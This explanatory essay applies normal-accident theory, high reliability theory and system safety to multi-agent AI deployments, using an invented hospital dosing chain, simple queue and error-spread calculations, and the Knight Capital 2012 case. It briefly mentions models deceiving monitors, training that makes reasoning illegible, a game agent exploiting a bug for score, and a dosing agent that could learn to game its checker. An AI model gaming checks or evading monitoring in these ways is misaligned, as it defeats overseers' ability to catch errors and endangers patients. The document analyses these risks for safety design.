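# Reducing coupling and opacity in safety-relevant AI deployments: design measures, rules and their costs

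## Coupling, opacity and the measures that reduce them

Coupling and opacity help explain why a small fault in one part of a system sometimes brings down the rest. Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part affects another. Opacity is the extent to which the people responsible for a system cannot see, or later reconstruct, what it is doing and why. Both matter most in safety-relevant deployments of artificial intelligence, where a failure can injure people or disrupt services they depend on. For example, the Australian telephone company Telstra has run a trial in which AI agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware.

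An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for the Australian government, includes the Telstra trial. Reid and colleagues count as a link between agents any channel through which one affects another, whether a message, a call from one program to another or a file that both can edit. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or a result to another. A cascade is a series of failures in which one agent's failure causes the next agent's.

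### Perrow's two dimensions

The vocabulary comes from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed a general theory from his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999). Perrow says two items are tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them, so that what happens in one directly affects the other. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied this definition to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018).

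Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay and allows other routes. It often has buffers and substitutes by chance, whereas a tightly coupled system has only those its designers built in. This matters especially for software, because a chain of programs that finishes in seconds has no spare minutes unless its designers add them.

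The other dimension is how the parts interact. In a linear system, the parts are separate, each connection has one purpose, and operators can see the system's state directly. In a complex system, parts share connections and feed back on one another, and operators infer the state from indirect signs. Two small failures can then combine in a way that no designer foresaw.

The two dimensions give four combinations:

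- A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. Small failures combine unexpectedly, and the result spreads before anyone has understood it.
- A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Everyone can understand the failure of one part, but nobody can isolate it from the others.
- A university is complex and loosely coupled. Much happens there that nobody planned, but another teacher can step in for an absent one, and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.
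- An assembly line is linear, because a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. With stocks of parts between the stations it is loosely coupled as well.

A system can move between these positions. Perrow notes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow lanes loosened it. He thought occasional accidents were inevitable in systems that stay both complex and tightly coupled, but safety engineers dispute this.

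Some recent writing on AI uses "coupling" differently. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "Strong Coupling" among its risks, meaning agents that are too close and too similar. Similarity is better treated separately, because its danger is common-cause failure, which can happen even to agents that have no link. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same underlying model. Perrow classed shared connections of this kind under complexity.

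### Where opacity comes from

Part of the opacity lies inside the model. Maas points out that engineers often cannot reconstruct why a neural network produced a given output, and that this also keeps operators from learning from near misses, because they don't know what one would look like. Current language models write out intermediate reasoning, which helps. Reid and colleagues call monitoring that reasoning the best tool now available for detecting deception by a model, but warn that training for performance can make the reasoning harder to read. They cite the developer's documentation for the model Fable 5, which discusses illegible reasoning after such training.

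A system can be opaque even if each model in it is not. When several agents share a task, no single record holds all the information needed to explain the outcome. Reid and colleagues observe that harm can emerge from many actions that were each reasonable by themselves, so there may be no decisive step to find. *EAIR* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in companies' multi-agent systems, therefore looks at the boundaries between agents, and it lists normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated its categories.

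Opacity also arises when organisations do not disclose what they know. An earlier study from the Australian group, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), attributes the scarcity of publicly reported agent failures to companies' concern for their reputation. Maas adds that a company may fear that details of an incident would reveal how its system works, and that a team close to a deadline may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks minor. A duty to report incidents might reduce this kind of opacity, which research into the internal workings of models does not address, but it would not make the models easier to understand.

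### Maas's proposals of 2018

The present agenda builds on an argument by Maas, who extended earlier work by John Borrie and Paul Scharre on the risks of autonomous weapons to civilian uses of AI. He argued that many AI systems are both opaque and tightly coupled, and that some act faster than the reactors and early-warning networks of the older accident literature, so a human supervisor may notice an error too late to stop it. He therefore advised regulators not to rely on a human in the loop alone, because without other changes that person mostly serves to take the blame.

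He proposed instead to reduce either the coupling or the opacity of AI systems wherever possible, and to limit their autonomy or speed outside the environments their makers intended them for. Organisations should share incident reports and good practice. Regulators should support research into explainable AI and encourage variety in the architectures in use, so that one flaw does not affect every system at once.

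He called all this "largely speculative", which is fair. In the paper he tests none of the proposals and argues mainly by analogy with nuclear, military and financial cases. Most of the proposals also depend on knowing in which applications one can add slack or reduce opacity without losing overall performance, and he leaves that question to later research.

Maas thought some uses of AI were less exposed than others. Where a human organisation acts on the output at its own pace, as courts do with software that informs sentencing, there is time to catch an error. But Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, who later applied Perrow's framework to AI in *Viewpoint*, expect algorithms to interact directly as they spread, and so to become tightly coupled.

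### An invented example: a dose of medicine

The invented chain below is set in a hospital because Perrow counts hospitals among the complex and tightly coupled systems. It is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice, since Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry up to mid-2026 that organisations rarely build systems of deliberately connected agents, apart from coding tools that hand sub-tasks to helper agents.

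Suppose one agent summarises a patient's notes. A second reads the summary and proposes a dose. A third checks the proposal, a pharmacist approves it on a screen, and an automated cabinet releases the drug. The second and third agents run on the same model.

| Step | Link to the next step | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent summarises the notes | Tight: the dosing agent starts within seconds | Which notes the summary omits, and why |
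| Agent proposes a dose | Tight: the check starts at once | How the model arrived at the figure |
| Agent checks the dose | Loose on a quiet day, tighter when proposals queue up | That the checker read the same summary and shares a model with the dosing agent |
| Pharmacist approves | Tight: the cabinet unlocks immediately | How much of the record the pharmacist read |
| Cabinet dispenses | No way back once the patient has taken the drug | Which summary lay behind this dose |

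Suppose the summary omits one line, a test result showing that the patient's kidneys are failing. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so the usual dose is too high. The dosing agent proposes the usual dose, and the checking agent compares it with the summary and passes it. The pharmacist sees a normal dose marked as passed and approves it, and the cabinet opens.

This chain is not a linear system in Perrow's sense, though it is a straight line on paper and a manager might well take it for one. The checker looks like an independent safeguard but depends on the same summary and the same model as the agent it checks, and the pharmacist has only indirect information about the patient. Opacity from outside the hospital may add to this, since the supplier of the summarising agent may have heard of similar omissions elsewhere without telling anyone.

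### The measures and what they may cost

Separation, or decoupling, removes or restricts a link so that a fault in one part does not automatically reach another. The hospital could give the checking agent the original notes instead of the summary. It could also narrow the link between the first two agents. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass on a fixed form with named fields instead of free text. If the summarising agent leaves the kidney function field empty, the dosing agent stops and asks for the value. The form also makes the handoff easier to inspect, which reduces some of the opacity.

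In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favours building systems from modules, because a failure in one module stays there and engineers can test each module by itself. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Controllers work in separate sectors, pass aircraft from one sector to the next under strict rules, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time.

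Reducing coupling and opacity usually lowers performance. Designers choose tight coupling because it often gives more function and efficiency, although Dulac and colleagues think simpler, decoupled designs can usually reach the same basic goals. Perrow cites Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American type, but far less efficient. Narrowing an AI agent's scope also leaves it less flexibility to solve unusual problems.

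Slack keeps the existing links and adds spare time, capacity or stock between them. The hospital might hold every unusual dose for ten minutes, or keep a second pharmacist on duty during busy hours. Reid and colleagues list cancellation windows and rollback (returning a system to an earlier good state) among the ways to recover from a failure, but no one can roll back a drug that a patient has swallowed, so the pause has to come before the cabinet opens. The hold also makes patients in pain wait ten minutes, and the hospital has to pay the second pharmacist even on quiet days. Staged release applies the same idea to changes in the system. The hospital tries a new model on one ward and widens its use only if the measurements stay normal.

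A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts an activity when a measured threshold is crossed, and sets the terms for restarting it. (The term also refers to a method of training models to break off harmful outputs, which is not meant here.) The hospital's rule might halt automatic dispensing if pharmacists reject more than 5% of proposals within an hour, and allow a restart only after a senior pharmacist has reviewed the rejections. Such a rule reduces coupling only after something measurable has gone wrong. It would not respond to the missing kidney result, because it led to no rejections, and if the rule were triggered by mistake, it would delay correct doses as well as wrong ones.

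A stop is any interruption of a running AI system, whether by software, a company, a court or a public authority. A circuit breaker is one kind of stop. Stops become harder to arrange as more organisations share a system. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has yet brought operators together to build a stop that works across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one.

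Halting the chain is safe only if patients still get their medicine. This requires a fallback, a simpler and better understood way of operating that a system switches to when its AI component cannot be trusted. In the hospital, pharmacists would work out doses from the notes and a reference table. This loosens the coupling by providing another way to reach the goal, and it reduces opacity because the staff understand every step. But it needs enough staff who have kept up the skill. A hospital that cut its pharmacy staff after installing the agents may be unable to use its fallback.

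Monitors reduce opacity. A monitor is a person or program that watches inputs, outputs, internal states or actions for signs of failure. The example already contains two, the checking agent and the pharmacist, but neither prevents harm unless its warnings lead to the process being stopped. Monitors cost money to run, raise false alarms and compete for human attention. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of approvals begin to grant them without proper checking. Maas also objects that sensors and automatic fail-safes are additional parts that can themselves fail unnoticed and encourage misplaced trust. Dulac and colleagues describe a physical example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

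An audit trail also reduces opacity, but mostly after the event. It is a record complete enough for someone else to reconstruct what a system did and on whose authority. For agents, that means keeping the inputs, the intermediate reasoning, each tool use and its result, and the messages between agents. Reid and colleagues would also log what each agent inferred from the message it received, so that an investigator can find where an error entered. The hospital could then trace the overdose back to the missing line, which would not help this patient but might protect later ones. Keeping the trail takes storage and engineering time and exposes private medical data, though some laws require logging regardless. If the three agents came from three suppliers, each supplier's log would by default cover only its own system, and the hospital would need the suppliers' agreement to combine them.

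## What accident theory and simple models predict

How far these measures can prevent accidents depends on what causes accidents, and researchers disagree about that. Safety engineers dispute Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable, and sociologists who studied unusually safe organisations also think he was too pessimistic.

### Perrow's argument that accidents are normal

Perrow's starting point in *Accidents, Normal* is that nothing people build is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment can be faulty. People therefore add safeguards such as spare parts, buffers and alarms, but occasionally an unforeseen combination of small failures gets past them all. Perrow calls the resulting accident "normal" because it follows from the structure of the system, though he expects such accidents to be rare.

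The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse when they followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

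He distinguishes these system accidents from component failure accidents, which are far more frequent and, in his view, preventable. The chemical release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* all fall outside his theory, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He blames many preventable accidents on production pressure, investigations that look no further than the operator, and owners who leave the public to bear the consequences.

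He concludes that trying harder is not enough for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, and that society should abandon them, shrink them or redesign them with looser coupling and more linear interactions. He also reports reassuring evidence from the year 2000 computer problem. Many small systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated, which he took as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

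### Central or local control

Perrow also argued that complex, tightly coupled systems need both central and local control, which an organisation can hardly provide at once. Tight coupling calls for central control because events follow one another quickly in a fixed order and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for local control because only the operators near the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine unexpectedly. Perrow found that managers of risky systems usually erred towards central control, though he granted that an immediate central response to a failure had advantages. The only clear solution he saw was a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

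Tight coupling in the hospital is a reason to let one person or rule halt every dispensing cabinet at once, since a faulty summarising agent may be omitting results on every ward. But the hospital's complexity is also a reason to let ward pharmacists depart from the rules, because only someone near the patient may notice signs of illness that the summary does not explain.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, give a different version of the dilemma, in which decentralising an organisation loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising does the reverse. Perrow's claim is about which form of control a system needs, whereas theirs is about what each form does to the system. The two claims are easy to confuse but can lead to different advice.

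### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and colleagues later listed five habits that these organisations share. Their members are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from errors and defer to whoever has the relevant experience.

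These researchers had an answer to Perrow's dilemma. A recollection in *Organizing for Reliability* of the early work describes organisations that had different authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency periods. Williams and Yampolskiy interpret such organisations as decentralising decisions but centralising goals and culture, so that people who act independently still act alike. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

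Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that this example proves less than it seems to. The sailor may only call off a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic near the ship. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and such near misses have happened. A pharmacist who rejects a dose is more like this pilot, because withholding a drug can also hurt the patient. Permission to stop is therefore not a complete safety measure in a hospital.

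Their broader objection is to how the researchers chose their cases. A study that picks organisations for their good records cannot show that the habits it finds caused those records. The organisations were also unusual. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was either their purpose or, as on aircraft carriers in peacetime, conflicted little with it. A company that introduces a new language model every few months lacks the first two advantages, though it may have the third.

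Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system to try to compare them directly. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses can show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. Without an agreed measure of success, each side can cite the same evidence as support.

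### Testing Perrow's theory

A fair test of Perrow's theory would measure complexity and coupling before counting accidents. Leveson and colleagues object that he defined both vaguely and placed whole industries on a chart by judgement. Perrow partly conceded this in a footnote to his book, writing that he might have inferred an industry's position from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If he did, using a match between the chart and the accident record as evidence for the theory would be circular.

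They think the chart matches the accident record poorly anyway. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in its dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining ranks low on the chart but has always been dangerous. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing industries with many accidents. That example is weaker because Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing, as both complex and tightly coupled.

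A defender of Perrow can answer that overall accident rates don't test his theory, since component failures cause most accidents everywhere and the theory covers only the rest. That defence works, but it makes the theory less useful. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too ill-defined to make clear which accidents belong in it. As Leveson and colleagues read Perrow, system accidents differ from component failure accidents only in whether anyone could have anticipated how the failures combined. By that standard, the hospital's overdose is a system accident if nobody realised that the checking agent read the same summary, and a component failure accident if an engineer had noticed.

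Researchers sometimes classify the same event differently. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) presents Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow says it was not a system accident.

A better reply is to measure complexity and coupling. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker defined both precisely enough to compare chemical plants, and that their results supported and extended his theory. This is only one industry, and the account comes from the theory's author, but it shows that the theory can be tested.

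Another reply, from Shrivastava and colleagues as summarised by Williams and Yampolskiy, is that the two theories describe different periods in an organisation's life. High reliability theory fits the years when good habits hold, and Perrow's theory fits the moment when a sudden demand exposes their decay. Shrivastava and colleagues add that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if the expected wait is longer than the life of the system. That is true of a single plant, but the expected wait is shorter when many sites use the same system. If a flaw in the dosing agent caused one fatal accident in 1,000 years of use at one hospital, 1,000 hospitals using the same agent would expect about one such accident a year.

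### Leveson's system safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that complexity and coupling raise risk but argues that they result from engineers' design choices, not from the industry itself. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, while spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also reject his treatment of complexity and coupling as independent, arguing that coupling produces complexity because each dependence between parts creates more ways for them to interact. If that is right, cutting a link between two agents should also make the system easier to understand.

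Leveson mainly criticizes both Perrow and the high reliability researchers for confusing safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts were reliable in this sense, so more reliable parts would not have saved it. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers knew they would. The software followed its specification by treating these signals as a sign of landing, and it shut the engines down too early.

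Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify the states that the whole system must never enter, then make someone or something responsible for preventing each one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her approach to AI and sets out four conditions for control. The controller, which may be a person or a program, must have a goal that includes the safety limits, be able to act on the process, be able to observe its state, and have an adequate model of how it works.

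The hospital's pharmacist meets only the first two conditions. The pharmacist wants to prevent harmful doses and can reject one, but sees a summary that omits the kidney result and so assumes the patient's kidneys work. A direct feed of recent test results would help, whereas a second approval button would not, because it would add another way to act but no new information.

Most of the evidence for system safety comes from analyses by the people who developed it. In a simulation of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, Leveson and her colleagues found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because it caused more rework. It also made the design much less safe, whereas early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. These results come from a model, not from comparing accident rates in organisations with and without the method, so system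 safety has not yet passed the kind of test its advocates ask of Perrow's theory.

### Why safety devices can cause accidents

Perrow and Leveson agree that a safeguard can make a system more dangerous, partly because, as Maas noted, it is another part that can fail, as a safety device did at Three Mile Island. Two pressure gauges there also gave conflicting readings, and Williams and Yampolskiy cite them as instruments that added confusion when people needed information. For explainable AI, they conclude that a system that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to repair than one that gives a plausible but false explanation. Testing a safeguard also carries risk. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

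People also take more risks when they feel protected. *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two rubber rings at each joint, so that the second would hold if the first failed. Leveson and colleagues write that the two rings were not independent, because the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. They add that the second ring made managers believe the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first ring failed, and that this belief contributed to the decision to launch.

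Perrow concludes that efforts to make complex systems safer tend to defeat themselves by adding complexity. Leveson and colleagues think this follows only if safety means adding redundant parts and protective devices, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive methods. Engineers can instead remove the hazard, replace a dangerous material, simplify the design, separate its parts, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. They say redundancy protects against random failures of single parts in loosely coupled systems, but not against design errors, because every copy has the same error.

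In the hospital, this favours measures that remove something from the system. If the dosing agent cannot order more than a fixed maximum, no other agent has to monitor that limit. A third checking agent would add a program to maintain and a log to read, and it would give the pharmacist another reason to trust a green tick.

### How researchers have applied the theories to AI

Bianchi and colleagues classed the AI of their day as complex but loosely coupled, because few products then passed one model's output to another. They added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties, complexity and coupling. Availability means that anyone with modest skills can run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so failures can start in many places. Incompleteness means that people deploy models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

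They also give translation software as an example of a system that became more complex as its design became simpler to draw. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers checked the result of each. Now a single neural network does the whole job, with no intermediate results to check. For a car that combines automated driving with a language model, they suggest a confirmation screen before each operation to keep coupling low. This works only if someone reads the screen and has time to respond, which is doubtful in a moving car.

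The scheme in Williams and Yampolskiy is more detailed. For each thing that the AI can affect, the analyst estimates how long the effect takes, how visible the system's state is, how often a person looks, and how easily that person could correct a fault. The analyst then rates coupling and interactions and reads off the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderately complex interactions | Complex interactions |
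|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

The hospital chain would fall in the top right cell. A ten-minute hold before the cabinet opens might reduce the chain's coupling to medium, and giving the checking agent the original notes might make the chain's interactions only moderately complex, which would lower the risk to medium. Williams and Yampolskiy also recommend a backup without AI wherever a fault would be hard to correct and the system cannot go offline.

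Where the risk is medium or higher, they also advise reducing complexity around the AI component and adding central control. This rule is harder to follow because they also say that centralising tightens coupling, so the same step could lower the risk from complexity and raise the risk from coupling.

The scores are also partly guesswork, as the two researchers admit. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. Before publication, they added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person.

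Drawing mainly on Leveson, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers mistake the quality of a component for the safety of the system around it. (AUC is a common score for classifier accuracy.) On this view, a good benchmark result, an output filter or a second model that screens for harmful requests may be useful, but none of them shows that a deployment is safe.

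In one of their examples, an American health care program selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Its developers considered bias but overlooked that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions. The program therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

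Kroll and colleagues find the same organisational faults in many disasters and in the AI industry, including constant haste, suppressed bad news and responsibility pushed down to operators. The resemblance is plausible, but their list is drawn from disasters, and Perrow noticed a similar weakness in accident investigations. Investigators blame the conditions they find at the site, and nobody examines the plants where the same conditions existed and nothing happened. Many hurried companies never have a disaster, so the list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how likely it is.

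### A calculation of slack

Unlike these theories, a simple queue model gives a number for how much slack a pharmacy needs, if one accepts its assumptions. The figures in this calculation and the next two are invented.

One pharmacist reviews every proposed dose, averaging 12 reviews an hour while busy. Orders arrive at random, independently of one another. Review times also vary at random, and the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The pharmacist takes orders in turn, nobody withdraws an order, and the load stays constant long enough for the queue to reach a steady state.

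Let λ be the number of orders that arrive in an hour, μ the number the pharmacist can review in an hour, and W the average time in hours that an order spends waiting and under review. On average λW orders are then present at any moment. A new order has to wait for those reviews and then for its own, each of which takes 1/μ hours on average. So W = (λW + 1)/μ, which gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

| Orders an hour | Share of time the pharmacist is busy | Orders present on average | Average time per order |
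|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | 60 minutes |

Raising the load from 9 to 11 orders an hour triples the average time an order takes. A new monitor that referred two doubtful doses an hour to the pharmacist would have the same effect as two orders from additional patients, even if most of the referrals were false alarms. Some orders take much longer than the average, and at 11 an hour about one in seven takes more than two hours.

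At 11 orders an hour, adding a second pharmacist who works at the same speed cuts the average time per order from 60 minutes to just over six. Each pharmacist would then be busy less than half the time, and an administrator might mistake the idle time for waste.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time at 11 orders an hour would be about 33 minutes. A queue that starts empty would take more than a day of constant load to approach the 60-minute average, so the average over one busy afternoon would be lower. The steep rise near full capacity does not depend on these details.

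### A calculation of spread

The second model concerns how far an error spreads. Suppose the hospital has added more agents, so that three later steps read each output, for example one that proposes doses, one that schedules tests and one that writes discharge letters. Each step has a 50% chance of accepting an error in what it reads and repeating it in its own output, independently of the other steps. The chain of steps has no end.

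Each error then produces 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new ones on average. After ten rounds of handoffs, one omission in a summary has led to 171 errors, counting the first. If a check at every handoff stops 40% of the errors that would otherwise pass, each error produces 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new ones, and the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A check that stops 60% reduces the multiplier to 0.6 and the total to 2.5.

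The multiplier has to stay below 1, so the check must stop more than a third of the errors. A weaker check only slows their growth. Raising the share of errors stopped from 40% to 60% cuts the expected total from 10 to 2.5, while raising it further to 80% cuts the total only to about 1.4. Removing links also lowers the multiplier. If only one later step reads each output, the multiplier is 0.5 and the expected total is 2, even without a check.

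Slack gives people more time but does not change the multiplier. If each handoff takes ten seconds, the ten rounds take less than two minutes. With a ten-minute hold at each handoff, they take 100 minutes, so somebody may notice.

In the model, about 24% of errors die out by chance, even with a multiplier of 1.5 and no check. A hospital that saw one or two errors disappear this way could easily conclude, wrongly, that its agents correct one another.

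### A calculation of redundancy

Suppose three checks examine every proposed dose, and each misses 10% of wrong doses. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given wrong dose with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so on average one in 1,000 wrong doses reaches a patient.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses are shared, because all three checks read the same defective summary or run on the same model. All three then miss the same 3% of wrong doses. Each check's remaining misses, about 7% of wrong doses, are independent, and all three checks miss the same dose this way only about 0.04% of the time. The joint miss rate is therefore about 3%, so some 30 wrong doses in 1,000 reach patients instead of one.

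A fourth check with the same weakness would barely reduce the joint miss rate, because the shared 3% would remain. A fourth check that also missed 10%, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the joint miss rate to about 0.3%. In the hospital, this independent check might be a simple program that compares the dose with kidney results taken directly from the laboratory. The 30% is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes.

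Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often rely on the first version of this calculation. These organisations multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, sometimes trusting the manufacturer's estimates, and then dismiss the small product as negligible. If the hospital relied on the 0.1% figure, it would underestimate its risk by a factor of about 30.

### People and agents adapt

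All three calculations keep behaviour fixed. The pharmacist works at the same pace however long the queue is, and a check stops the same share of errors every month. In practice, people and agents respond to the measures, sometimes in ways that cancel their effects.

The pharmacist reviewing the queue has a strong incentive to hurry. Completing 15 reviews an hour instead of 12 means spending one minute less on each, and when 11 orders arrive an hour, it cuts the average turnaround from 60 minutes to 15. Patients and managers would see the shorter wait at once, while the missed errors might never be discovered. Delay can also raise the arrival rate if an agent resends its request whenever it gets no answer. Repeated requests of this kind can overload a computing service.

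Redundancy can make a system less safe if it makes people less careful. Suppose a hospital has two human checkers who each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. The hospital then adds a third checker, and each begins to rely on the others. If this raises each checker's miss rate to 22%, and their misses are still independent, about 1.06% of errors get past all three, slightly more than before.

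Agents can adapt through training. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a program that was trained to maximise its score in a video game and found a bug that let it raise the score without playing on. If a supplier trained the dosing agent on whether the checking agent passed its proposals, the dosing agent could learn to write proposals that pass whether or not the dose is right. A check that once stopped 60% of errors might then stop fewer than a third, and errors would begin to multiply again.

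The slowest change is what the sociologist Scott Snook called practical drift, in which daily practice gradually departs from written procedure. Staff might start to skip the ten-minute hold for doses they see often. For months this would save time and harm nobody, and each uneventful week would make the hold look less necessary. Then a new model might begin to omit test results, and the hospital would need the hold after staff had stopped observing it. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, proposes modelling such feedback between success, pressure and caution directly. To use such a model, the hospital would need to know how quickly its staff relax after a quiet month, which is much harder to measure than the number of orders in an hour.

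## Accident reports: what failed and what was changed

Accident reports describe how safety measures worked in practice, including how people and software departed from the plan. The four main cases here involve a stockbroker's order router, a self-driving test car, a fleet of robotaxis and a large group of AI agents in a security test. The router was conventional trading software, but the people supervising it noticed the error too late to prevent most of the damage, which is the problem Maas expected with fast AI systems.

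An accident report usually cannot give a failure rate because, as Perrow noted, investigators seldom examine the places where nothing went wrong. They also cannot repeat the accident with the proposed remedy in place, so a claim that the remedy would have prevented it rests on reasoning, simulation or a staged test. Some of the accounts are less independent than others. Federal agencies investigated the router and the test car, but the evidence on the robotaxis comes mainly from the company and from city agencies that want stricter rules. Much of the public information about the AI agents comes from the company that ran them.

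### Knight Capital's order router, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that sent orders to the exchanges, traded billions of dollars of shares by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, describes the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

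The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. In late July 2012 a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

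When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. From 212 parent orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

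The tight coupling was between the router and the market. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

Staff had some of the information they needed, but not in a form they could use. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 automated e-mails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring program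 sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, before anyone could have read a screen. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies whose losses went too far, so the firm knew how to build one.

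Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but the old function then started on those servers too. Restoring the earlier code was no longer safe because incoming orders now carried the setting that activated the old function. Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the router kept trading while they searched for the cause.

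The SEC's Market Access Rule already required most of the missing controls. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop two kinds of order before they reach the market:

- Orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
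- Orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is out of range, individually or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates.

The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Leveson criticises this mistake of assuming that a system is safe because its parts are reliable.

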